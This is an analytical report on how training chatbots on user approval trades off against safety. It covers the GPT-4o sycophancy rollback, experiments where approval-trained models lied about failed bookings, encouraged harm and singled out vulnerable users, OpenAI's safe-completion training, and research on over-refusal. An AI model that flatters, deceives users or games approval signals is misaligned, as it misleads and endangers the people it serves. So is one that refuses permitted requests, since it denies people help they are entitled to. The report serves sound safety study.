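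Users complained immediately that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and the people in the A/B test had liked HH, so it is unclear what the average user thought.

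The previous version, GG, dated from late March and was also somewhat sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI still went back to GG rather than an older version, which would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. GG's sycophancy makes it a poor baseline for measuring how training on approval changed the model.

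### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI published its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. The weights on these signals shape the resulting model. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this change and others, including changes to memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

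A thumbs rating scores one reply, while the side-by-side choices behind LUPO rank two. OpenAI does not mention LUPO in the post-mortem. Both methods reward approval, but the evidence doesn't establish that LUPO in particular caused the April failure.

The A/B test was a weak check on this training because it measured much the same thing the training had rewarded, which was whether HH pleased users. OpenAI judges its A/B tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The vibe check was more independent, and it did raise a concern. OpenAI concedes that launching the model because of the positive signals from users was "the wrong call".

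The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI maintains that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. The employees who described the Slack channel suggest that people had identified the problem by name. Both accounts may describe the same conversations, since gushing at users is also a matter of tone. But by OpenAI's account the company lacked a test for sycophancy, whereas by the employees' account it had already identified the problem and shipped the model anyway. In both accounts, OpenAI gave user metrics more weight than the objections of the staff whose job was to judge the model's behaviour.

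HH had passed its safety tests. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI also checked answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy and a competitor, Anthropic, had developed a test for it in 2022. The safety tests would probably have stopped a model with a large rise in harmful compliance, but might not have stopped one with a small rise. If the limit were 5% of harmful requests answered, candidates that answered 2% and 4% would both pass. A company that then chose the one that brought more users back might well choose the less safe model without intending to.

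OpenAI promised to treat faults in personality, reliability and honesty as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results are good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, an opt-in trial phase before some releases, and notes on known limitations with each update. Outsiders can read the notes but can't see whether a vibe check has blocked a launch since.

Some safety ideas stalled in this period for reasons other than commercial pressure. In March 2025 OpenAI and researchers at MIT published work that included a month-long study of 981 people, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The safety researchers suggested prompting people in marathon sessions to take a break, which would presumably reduce usage. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to push the product team, and that the idea lapsed for months.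 Three employees also said that some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough.

### How a reward for approval could weaken refusals

No published figure shows that HH refused fewer harmful requests than GG or any earlier version, and its sycophancy doesn't imply that it did. Asking for praise for a cereal cafe doesn't violate a safety policy, and a flattering answer counts as neither a refusal nor harmful compliance. OpenAI also found that the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. These behaviours are more serious, but a test that counts how often a model answers forbidden requests could miss them. Lawsuits over GPT-4o, such as the one by the parents of the teenager Adam Raine, involve ChatGPT's separate rules on suicide and self-harm.

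Still, a reward for approval should affect refusals too, because users dislike them. Suppose a developer scores each reply by

*R* = (1 − *w*) × *S* + *w* × *U*

where *U* is predicted user approval, *S* combines all the other signals, including safety, and *w* is the weight on approval. For a given request, let *s* be the margin by which *S* favours refusing, and *u* the margin by which users favour an answer. Training then pushes the model towards refusal only if

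*s* > *u* × *w* / (1 − *w*)

A request for a bomb design might have *s* = 3 and a doubtful request *s* = 0.5, with *u* = 2 for both. At *w* = 0.1 the right-hand side is 0.22, so training favours refusing both. At *w* = 0.3 it is 0.86, so training favours answering the doubtful request but still refusing the bomb design. This change corrects a mistake if the doubtful request was harmless. Otherwise it reduces safety, and a test made up of blatantly harmful requests would not detect the reduction.

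In effect, the developer has raised the refusal threshold, as in the move from System A to System B. Training on approval could also make the model better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones if users penalized only mistaken refusals, but in Pasch's data they also penalized refusals of flagged prompts, only somewhat less heavily.

### Experiments with simulated approval

Several months before HH, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when approval is the only reward (*w* = 1 in the formula above). Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the model held conversations, and they trained it on the best-rated sixteenth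 as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They repeated this until the ratings levelled off.

The conversations fell into four groups. Some users wanted encouragement in a harmful habit, some were wondering whether to try something risky, some asked the model to book a flight or restaurant using a tool that always failed, and some asked political questions. Where the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the model adopted it within a few rounds. It told people that failed bookings had gone through, and it encouraged drug use, theft and violence. When a simulated pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medication from work, the model called her plan clever and advised her on how to avoid being noticed.

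Most safety policies would count that reply as harmful compliance, and the original model had almost always behaved properly outside the second group, so the experiment did find a loss of safety. But Williams and colleagues measured behaviors such as harmful encouragement and lying, not refusals. In many of these conversations the right response was good advice, which a refusal rate doesn't count.

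In a further experiment, only 2% of the users in the harmful-habits group rewarded bad advice. The model learned to identify those users using background information about them, and behaved well with everyone else. It could even learn from an arbitrary cue. When half the users were vulnerable and differed from the rest only in preferring red to blue, the model learned to identify them by that preference. If vulnerable users make up 2% of the total and such a model mistreats all of them, an average over all users would show a problem in only 2% of conversations.

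Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though it did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. But in the booking conversations, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and started steering users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

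These results all depend on simulated users that the researchers set up to reward bad behaviour, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. They argue that real harm would require only a small minority of users to behave this way, which is plausible for people who want encouragement in an addiction. But OpenAI combines approval with other rewards, and we can't tell from the experiment how much approval it takes to outweigh them.

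El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used a simulated audience in place of a single user. They had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members, who chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou then trained one version of each model on the winning messages alone and another to predict the audience's reasons as well. GPT-4o checked the trained models' new messages for faults such as false claims about a product.

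| Share of messages with the fault | Original model | Trained on winning messages | Trained on winning messages and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, misrepresented product | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, misrepresented product | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Llama, disinformation in posts | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Qwen, disinformation in posts | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |

Faults became more common in nine of the ten cases, which covered five kinds of fault in each of two models. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gains were not limited to the simulated audience.

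The link between sales gains and deception is weaker than El and Zou's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different versions of Llama. The version with the 6.3-point gain misrepresented products only 5.7% more often than the original, up from 2.28% to 2.41%. Qwen's sales rose by at most about half a point, yet its misrepresentations rose by 57% in one version and 40% in the other. Something besides success with the audience must have contributed, possibly the fine-tuning itself. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would help separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of audience success.

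None of the five checks measured refusals, and the tasks contained little for the models to refuse. The experiment supports the broad worry that training on approval can damage behaviour nobody meant to change, but it provides no evidence about refusals.

### Meta's test with real users

The most direct evidence comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Meta AI chatbot users' reactions, tested it on the live product and measured both kinds of refusal error.

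Their signal was the heart emoji, or Love reaction, which users attach to only about 0.1% of replies. The team chose it partly because it correlated with retention. When the share of a new user's first-day replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, after adjusting for factors such as the number of prompts sent. The figure for thumbs-up was 5%. This correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people stay.

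Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict whether a reply would get one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live A/B tests. They therefore propose using it to block releases that users would like less, alongside separate checks on safety, accuracy and helpfulness. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it chose HH, and its measures included return visits.

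They also noticed that the reward model sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal. This is the mechanism described above, appearing in data from a commercial product. Filtering out these examples with a safety classifier made little difference, so the team kept them and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract them.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and only the weight on hearts varied. Each version handled at least a million prompts in the live test.

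| | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |

The table doesn't show refusals weakening steadily as the weight on hearts increases. In the middle column, safety violations rose by 1.4 percentage points and false refusals fell by 1.1, as they would if the model had become slightly less inclined to refuse. But tripling the weight, in the last column, didn't increase violations any further, and false refusals went most of the way back up.

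The differences may also be partly noise. Han and colleagues give the two error rates without sample sizes or margins of error. Chance could easily produce a 1.4-point gap between two equally safe models if the safety test had 1,000 prompts, but probably not if it had 10,000. The test's prompts were adversarial, so the 11.4% is not the rate of violations in everyday use.

The helpfulness score fell by 16% at the highest weight, and the model became bubblier. It also started ending conversations for no reason, because users often leave a heart when they say goodbye. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. The heart signal seems to have changed the chatbot's manner much more than its willingness to answer harmful requests, and the public evidence suggests the same about HH. But hearts are mostly a reaction to warmth. A signal such as users' choices between a refusal and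 an answer might weaken refusals considerably more, and Meta did not test that.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI holds that it can use approval safely by limiting its weight. The company told Schechner and colleagues that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence on later models. A spokeswoman added that the company balances feedback with "expert review, multiple safety systems, and extensive testing" so that ChatGPT can be warm without being overly agreeable.

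Meta's results make this believable, at least for a mild signal used alongside a safety reward. Han and colleagues also disclosed their weights and both error rates, which a developer could publish to support the claim. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed either for the GPT-4o updates.

A company also has to revisit how much weight to give user approval. When OpenAI released the less agreeable GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that it was cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Later that year, in one of several internal memos about growth, he asked staff for "better use of user signals". He may have meant better data or a better method, neither of which has to reduce safety, or he may have meant giving user signals more weight. An outsider could distinguish these possibilities by running the same harmful and borderline requests through successive versions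 of ChatGPT, starting with one from before GG.

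## Safe completions: replacing refusals with limited answers

OpenAI trained its earlier models either to answer a risky request in full or to refuse it. It trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to help as far as the safety policy allows, an approach it calls safe completion. This training rewards helpfulness even on dangerous requests, so if helpfulness targets always weakened safety, it should have made the models less safe. OpenAI reports that they became both safer and more helpful. This is the strongest technical case that helpfulness targets need not weaken safety, although most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own tests.

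### Why yes-or-no refusals fail on dual-use requests

A dual-use request asks for something with both harmless and harmful uses. A question about how a virus infects cells could come from a biology student or from someone who wants to start an epidemic, and both might type the same words. Getting better at telling prompts apart, as in the move from System A to System C, doesn't help when the prompts are identical. A model that can only answer or refuse has to give both users the same reply, which will be wrong for one of them.

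*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with a request about fireworks. A user asks, in wording like that of an engineering exercise, for the specifications of a circuit that ignites a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. Both a professional display crew and someone building a bomb might need this information. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained to either answer or refuse, gave a complete answer with components and calculations. When the researchers asked for the same specifications more bluntly, first demanding to be told how to light the charge from a distance, o3 refused. Its reply depended on how suspicious the wording looked, even though the information was equally dangerous in both cases.

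Refusal training mostly teaches a model when to refuse, and teaches it much less about which details make an answer dangerous. Once the model classifies a request as harmless, little in this training limits how much detail it gives. A developer can protect against this by having the model refuse questions on whole subjects, such as virology, but the model then turns away many students and researchers.

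### How the new training works

Safe-completion training builds on deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used for o3, in which a model learns to reason about the written safety policy before it answers. In the supervised stage, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a prompt together with the policy for that type of request, such as illicit activity or privacy, and records its reasoning and answer. A second model, which also sees the policy, removes examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining examples without the policy text in the prompt, so the model learns to apply the policy from memory.

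For o3, the instructions in this stage offered a choice between complying and refusing. Safe-completion training offers three options:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
- general guidance without working details, if the policy restricts the content but doesn't forbid it
- a polite refusal with a short reason and some alternatives, if even a partial answer would be unsafe.

The larger change comes in the reinforcement learning stage. Two reward models score each reply between 0 and 1, one for safety (*s*) and one for helpfulness (*h*), and the reply earns

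*r* = *h* × *s*

A reply that follows the policy perfectly has *s* = 1, a severe or definite violation has *s* = 0, and minor or borderline violations fall in between. A reply can earn a high *h* directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and suggesting useful alternatives. When a full answer would break the policy, the indirect route is the model's best remaining way to earn a reward.

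The invented scores below show how this works for five possible replies to one dual-use request.

| Reply | Safety *s* | Helpfulness *h* | Reward *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical answer | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Flat refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| General guidance | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| General guidance plus one risky detail | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

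In the weighted sum used earlier to describe training on approval, a high enough approval score could outweigh a very poor safety score. Multiplying the two scores prevents this, because a reply with *s* = 0 earns nothing however helpful it is. But a flat refusal also earns almost nothing, so in this example the training discourages it about as strongly as the full technical answer.

The last row shows a weakness. Adding a risky detail raises the reward whenever it multiplies *h* by more than it divides *s*. Here it multiplies *h* by about 1.29 (0.9 / 0.7) but divides *s* by only 1.25 (1.0 / 0.8). A severe violation can't raise the reward this way if the safety model catches it, but a borderline one can. We might therefore expect a model trained this way to make fewer serious mistakes but still make small ones.

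GPT-5's reply to the first fireworks request is an example of the indirect route. It declined to give the specifications, explained why, and pointed the user to safety standards, manufacturers' data and licensed professionals. It also offered to draft a checklist for suppliers or a circuit template without numbers. This reply is much stricter than o3's, so safe-completion training doesn't always make a model more permissive. A legitimate display crew would get less help from GPT-5 than from o3, though more than from a flat refusal.

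### OpenAI's results by type of intent

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the first pair were similar to OpenAI's o4-mini and were meant to differ only in their safety training. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. These two also differ in their data, design and general ability, so the first pair is better evidence about the training method.

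The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, two-thirds of them about illicit activity. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by apparent intent, marked each reply as safe or unsafe under the policy, and then rated the safe replies for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

| Apparent intent | Safety, matched pair | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 | Helpfulness of safe replies, matched pair |
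|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Higher | Slightly higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | 9 points higher | Slightly higher |
| Malicious | About the same | 10 points higher | More than 1 point higher |

GPT-5 Thinking's safe replies were also more helpful than o3's for all three types of intent. The matched pair's results are evidence that safe completion improves both safety and helpfulness on dual-use requests, where the method should help most. In that pair, however, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one on malicious requests about illicit activity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor.

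They also had a model grade how harmful the unsafe replies were, without showing it OpenAI's policy. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe replies on these prompts, so additional minor violations can't fully explain its lower share. The matched pair were equally safe on these prompts, and the safe-completion model's safe replies scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

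Human reviewers broadly agreed with the automated grader. For 2,000 prompts about illicit activity, three to five reviewers compared each pair of replies, using their own judgement of what was safe.

| | Refusal-trained | Safe-completion |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair: replies rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Matched pair: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: replies rated safe | 85% | 90% |
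| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The reviewers also gave the lowest safety rating a third less often to the safe-completion model than to its counterpart in the matched pair, and half as often to GPT-5 Thinking as to o3.

### Problems with the comparison

OpenAI designed the training, wrote the policy, chose the prompts and built the automated graders. The training rewarded much the same qualities that the graders measured, so the graders could easily miss a fault that the reward models missed. OpenAI's A/B test of HH had the same weakness.

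The large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts is partly due to the rating scale. A flat refusal scores 1 by definition, and safety advice that doesn't help with the task scores 2. A model can therefore gain a point by adding a paragraph of advice to each refusal, which may well be an improvement, but a modest one.

The helpfulness averages also leave out unsafe replies, which can distort comparisons between models. Suppose a refusal-trained model gives full but unsafe answers to half of a set of dual-use prompts and refuses the rest. Its average helpfulness over all replies is 2.5, but its reported score is 1, because only the refusals count. If a safe-completion model gives every user general safety advice, its reported score is 2, even though its replies are less helpful on average. The human reviewers compared whole replies, safe or not, and still found safe completions more helpful,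 so leaving out unsafe replies can't account for the whole gain.

OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit activity at about the same time. Under the old policy, a model refused requests that looked too much like requests for advice on wrongdoing. The new policy restricts replies that would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, a model can now describe well-known car theft methods in broad terms, but can't give instructions. Some replies that the old policy would have counted as violations are therefore safe under the new one, so a safety score based on the new policy can't show whether harmful compliance, as the old policy defined it, rose. The human ratings again help because the reviewers never saw either policy. But OpenAI chose the reviewers for their record on knowledge-worker tasks, and a reviewer who knows little about weapons or hacking may not notice that a general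 answer contains the one detail an attacker was missing.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports more mixed results for gpt-5-main, the faster model that answers most ChatGPT questions. On a set of difficult conversations based on real use, gpt-5-main was significantly safer than GPT-4o on violent and non-violent illicit requests, which OpenAI credits to safe completions. It was significantly less safe on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content. OpenAI judged the sexual violations low in severity and promised improvements in both categories. The new training may not have caused these declines, but it helps less in such cases because removing details from a threat doesn't make it harmless, as it can with an overview of lock-picking.

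The choice between the two versions of GPT-5 also affects safety. When OpenAI added known jailbreaks (wordings designed to get around a model's safety training) to requests about non-violent crime, GPT-5 Thinking replied safely 99.5% of the time and gpt-5-main 93.4%. A router picks between them, and OpenAI trains it partly on user signals, such as when users switch models and which replies they prefer. User preferences could therefore influence safety through the router, even if the safe-completion reward doesn't include them.

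### When a limited answer still leaks

An independent test suggests that vagueness is a poor safeguard. For *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 sets of prompts with help from GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model. Each set contains benign, dual-use and malicious versions of the same basic task, along with four rewordings of the dual-use version. They tested 20 models and sorted the replies to the dual-use prompts by the kind of help given.

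| Type of reply to a dual-use prompt | Share of replies | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General answer on the requested topic | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

Uppaal and colleagues explain that a general answer can reveal how something works or where its weak points are, even without instructions. Models were more consistently safe when users asked for step-by-step plans than when they asked for explanations or help with troubleshooting. The figures show that a lack of instructions is weak evidence that an answer is safe. They don't prove that making an answer vaguer makes it more dangerous, since models may give general answers mostly to the riskiest prompts.

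They also show that a refusal rate is not very informative once flat refusals are rare. Only about 2% of the replies to dual-use prompts were refusals. Two models could both refuse 2% of the time while one mostly gave safer alternatives and the other mostly leaked useful details. Only grading the content of their replies would reveal the difference.

The safety of a reply can also still depend on how the prompt is worded, as it did when o3 was asked about fireworks. Across the 20 models, an average of 53% of the dual-use prompts got safe replies in all five wordings and 21% got unsafe replies in all five. For the remaining 25%, safety depended on the wording.

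GPT-5.4 had the best overall helpfulness score, 0.56 out of 1 against an average of 0.42, with unsafe replies counted as zero. But its average safety was similar to that of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from 2024, though GPT-5.4 was more consistent across the three versions of each task. Uppaal and colleagues took the dual-use prompts that each model had answered unsafely and asked the model what kind of answer would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, so it seems to have learned in training where the limit was but did not always stay within it.

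These results also depend on an automated grader, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was one of the models tested. On dual-use prompts, its harm ratings differed from those of human annotators by an average of 0.78 points on a 0-to-3 scale. The annotators, four computer science undergraduates, differed from one another by an average of 0.56 points. So the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 58% and 19% is large.

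*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more cautious approach, which leaves the boundary between answering and refusing unchanged and makes refusals more explanatory and constructive. This gives up the chance to answer more dual-use requests but avoids some of the leaks.

### What the audit of 21 models adds

The audit by Hasan and Biswas, which found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance, is better suited to assessing limited answers than a simple count of refusals. Hasan and Biswas sorted more than 7.1 million replies to four sets of test prompts into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers, so a cautious partial answer counts as safe if its content is safe.

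It is hard to decide when a limited answer counts as harmful compliance. Hasan and Biswas had two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, judge every reply. Across models and tests, the correlation between the two judges' over-refusal rates was 0.990, but for harmful compliance it was only 0.356. One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. Their verdicts differed mostly on replies that gave indirect help or combined help with warnings, which are common features of safe completions. So replacing refusals with limited answers makes harmful compliance harder to measure, and it also makes the refusal rate less informative.

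The audit's near-zero correlation is across different developers' models, but its detailed results can also be used to compare successive models from the same developer. These figures are for OR-Bench, with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge.

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 0.85% | 4.30% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 2.91% | 0.33% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
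| Llama-2-7B | 10.38% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.67% | 0.46% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.26% | 4.36% |

Alibaba seems to have reduced unsafe answers at the expense of more mistaken refusals between the first two versions of Qwen, then reduced mistaken refusals without losing the gain in safety. Meta cut mistaken refusals by two-thirds between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, with a rise in unsafe answers well within the margin of error. Llama-3.3-70B made very few mistaken refusals but gave many more unsafe answers, even though it was judging itself. It is also much larger than the other Llama models in the table, which makes the comparison less clean. The audit contains both trade-offs and joint gains, but it covers no proprietary models, so it can't confirm OpenAI's results for GPT-5.

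The two errors can also affect different groups of people. On ToxiGen, a hate speech test, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of benign prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 8.99% of toxic prompts about mental disability. Hasan and Biswas suspect that safety training data contains too few examples about disability. If so, a developer could reduce both errors by improving its data, without moving a threshold.

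### Why correct training examples still cause over-refusal

Training a model on harmless prompts that look dangerous, each paired with a helpful answer, only partly fixes over-refusal. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) investigate why in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*.

Lu and colleagues found that training a model to refuse toxic prompts also affects its responses to prompts that merely sound toxic, because both push the model's parameters in similar directions. Chen and colleagues add that refusals of harmful prompts reinforce one another. These refusals are repetitive, so they push the parameters in much the same direction, while helpful answers vary far more and push in many directions. In an idealised case, 200 equal pushes in one direction add up to 200, but 100 pushes in unrelated directions add up to only about 10, the square root of 100.

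To see the effect on one harmless prompt, let *m* be the model's preference for refusing it:

*m* = log P(refusal) − log P(helpful answer)

A small training step on harmful prompts changes this preference by approximately

Δ*m* ≈ *η* × (*g*_refuse − *g*_answer) · *g*_harmful

*η* is the step size. The three *g* terms are the gradients for refusing the harmless prompt, answering it and refusing the harmful prompts, and the dot product measures how closely two gradients align. If the gradient for refusing the harmless prompt aligns more closely with the harmful-prompt gradient than the gradient for answering does, Δ*m* is positive and the model becomes more inclined to refuse the harmless prompt. The team found this imbalance in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They also found that the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts looked distinct in its middle layers but overlapped more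 in later ones, as though it had lost some of the information that distinguishes them.

Their remedy, GOAL, finds the ten main directions in which harmful examples push the model and removes them from the updates for harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It also trains the model to separate its representations of the two groups. They trained each model on 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless look-alikes, and compared GOAL with ordinary fine-tuning on similar data.

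| Model | Version | OR-Bench hard prompts answered | CoCoNot prompts answered | Safety score on JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Original | 26% | 72% | 96% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 66% | 88% | 96% |
| | GOAL | 77% | 90% | 96% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Original | 20% | 68% | 96% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 59% | 85% | 97% |
| | GOAL | 73% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-it | Original | 62% | 77% | 90% |
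| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 58% | 81% | 96% |
| | GOAL | 70% | 88% | 97% |

For all three models, over-refusal fell and safety on this test held or improved. CoCoNot is the more demanding check because none of its prompts were used in training, while the training data included other prompts from the OR-Bench hard set. For the two Llama models, most of the gain came from ordinary fine-tuning with harmless look-alikes, and GOAL added less. On a second collection of safety tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat's score fell slightly, from 99.8% to 98.6%.

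The results are more direct evidence for the method than for the explanation. Chen and colleagues leave the updates from harmful prompts unchanged because weakening them might make the model less safe, so those updates still pull it towards refusal. The models are also small and fairly old, and the method might help less in a model that already distinguishes these prompts well.

### Training on reasons without refusal statements

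*Refuse without Refusal* proposes a simpler remedy, which is to train on the reasons alone. The experiments used four base models (models without any instruction training), each fine-tuned on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. A further version made the reasons specific, so that a reply about counterfeiting would name counterfeiting instead of "this kind of behaviour". The table shows the share of prompts that two of the models answered.

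| Model | Safety examples | Harmless, XSTest | Harmless, OKTest | Harmful, AdvBench | Harmful, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statement and reasons | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| | Reasons only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| | Specific reasons | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Statement and reasons | 49% | 55% | 1% | 0% |
| | Reasons only | 75% | 77% | 4% | 6% |
| | Specific reasons | 83% | 85% | 6% | 8% |

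Training on specific reasons made Mistral-7B more helpful, with a small loss of safety. It answered about 30 percentage points more of the harmless prompts, and 5 to 8 points more of the harmful ones. On four tests with jailbreaks, however, training on reasons alone was no worse than training on both statements and reasons. Llama complied with an average of 20% of harmful requests when trained on reasons alone and 21% when trained on both, and Mistral with 15% and 16%.

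Two further experiments with Llama suggest that repetition causes much of the over-refusal. In the first, every safety reply began with "Thank you for asking!" followed by the reasons. Although this phrase is not a refusal, the model answered only 44% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 71% without it. In the second, the training replies included a refusal statement only when the prompt contained a particular word, such as "shoot". The model then answered 72% of harmless prompts containing "shoot", down from 88%, while its answers to prompts about drugs or stealing did not change.

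A model trained this way turns down a harmful request by explaining the danger, often without saying that it won't help. When asked how to blow up a house, the Llama version replied that this was illegal and dangerous and suggested professional help for problems with the home. A developer who counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would miss this one and publish a lower refusal rate, even though the model had provided no harmful information.

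## GPT-5.3 Instant: a release that promised fewer refusals

On 3 March 2026 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's most-used model with GPT-5.3 Instant and told users to expect fewer unnecessary refusals. It also published safety scores for the new model and the two before it. The announcement and scores are the closest public evidence to a before-and-after test of how cutting refusals affects a consumer chatbot's safety. The scores fell in several categories, but the biggest change was an improvement, and OpenAI published only one of the two error rates a proper test needs.

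### Growth targets in late 2025

People used ChatGPT less after OpenAI made it less sycophantic in 2025, according to Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025), a column whose author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic. Usage had been flat since the summer, while Google's Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. That month, during what OpenAI called a "code orange", Nick Turley told staff in a memo that the company aimed to increase ChatGPT's daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's 'Code Red' Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT*, citing the *New York Times*, adds that executives thought the safer chatbot was not connecting with users.

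On 1 December Sam Altman raised the alert to "code red" in another memo, postponing advertising and other projects so that staff could concentrate on ChatGPT. OpenAI had financial reasons to worry about its users. *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) notes that OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion and needed subscription revenue to keep growing.

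The memo's first priority was to improve the model through "better use of user signals", the kind of data OpenAI had used to train GPT-4o. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman wanted OpenAI, for example, to top rankings like LMArena. Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken it there in November. Refusals lose votes on LMArena, which gives a team told to climb that leaderboard a reason to reduce refusals, though Pasch's figures suggest this reason is weak for most models.

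None of the main press accounts of the memo mentions refusals. eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red'* (2025) repeats the *Wall Street Journal*'s list of aims: personalisation, speed, reliability and the ability to "answer a wider range of questions". MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025) repeats the list from The Information, a technology news site: personalisation, image generation, speed and reliability. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares 'code red'* (2025) draws on both reports. Answering a wider range of questions could mean refusing fewer of them, but it could also mean broader knowledge or better web search.

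OpenAI had heard complaints about refusals by then. Platformer observed that in Altman's recent question-and-answer sessions, users seemed more upset about over-refusals than about safety.

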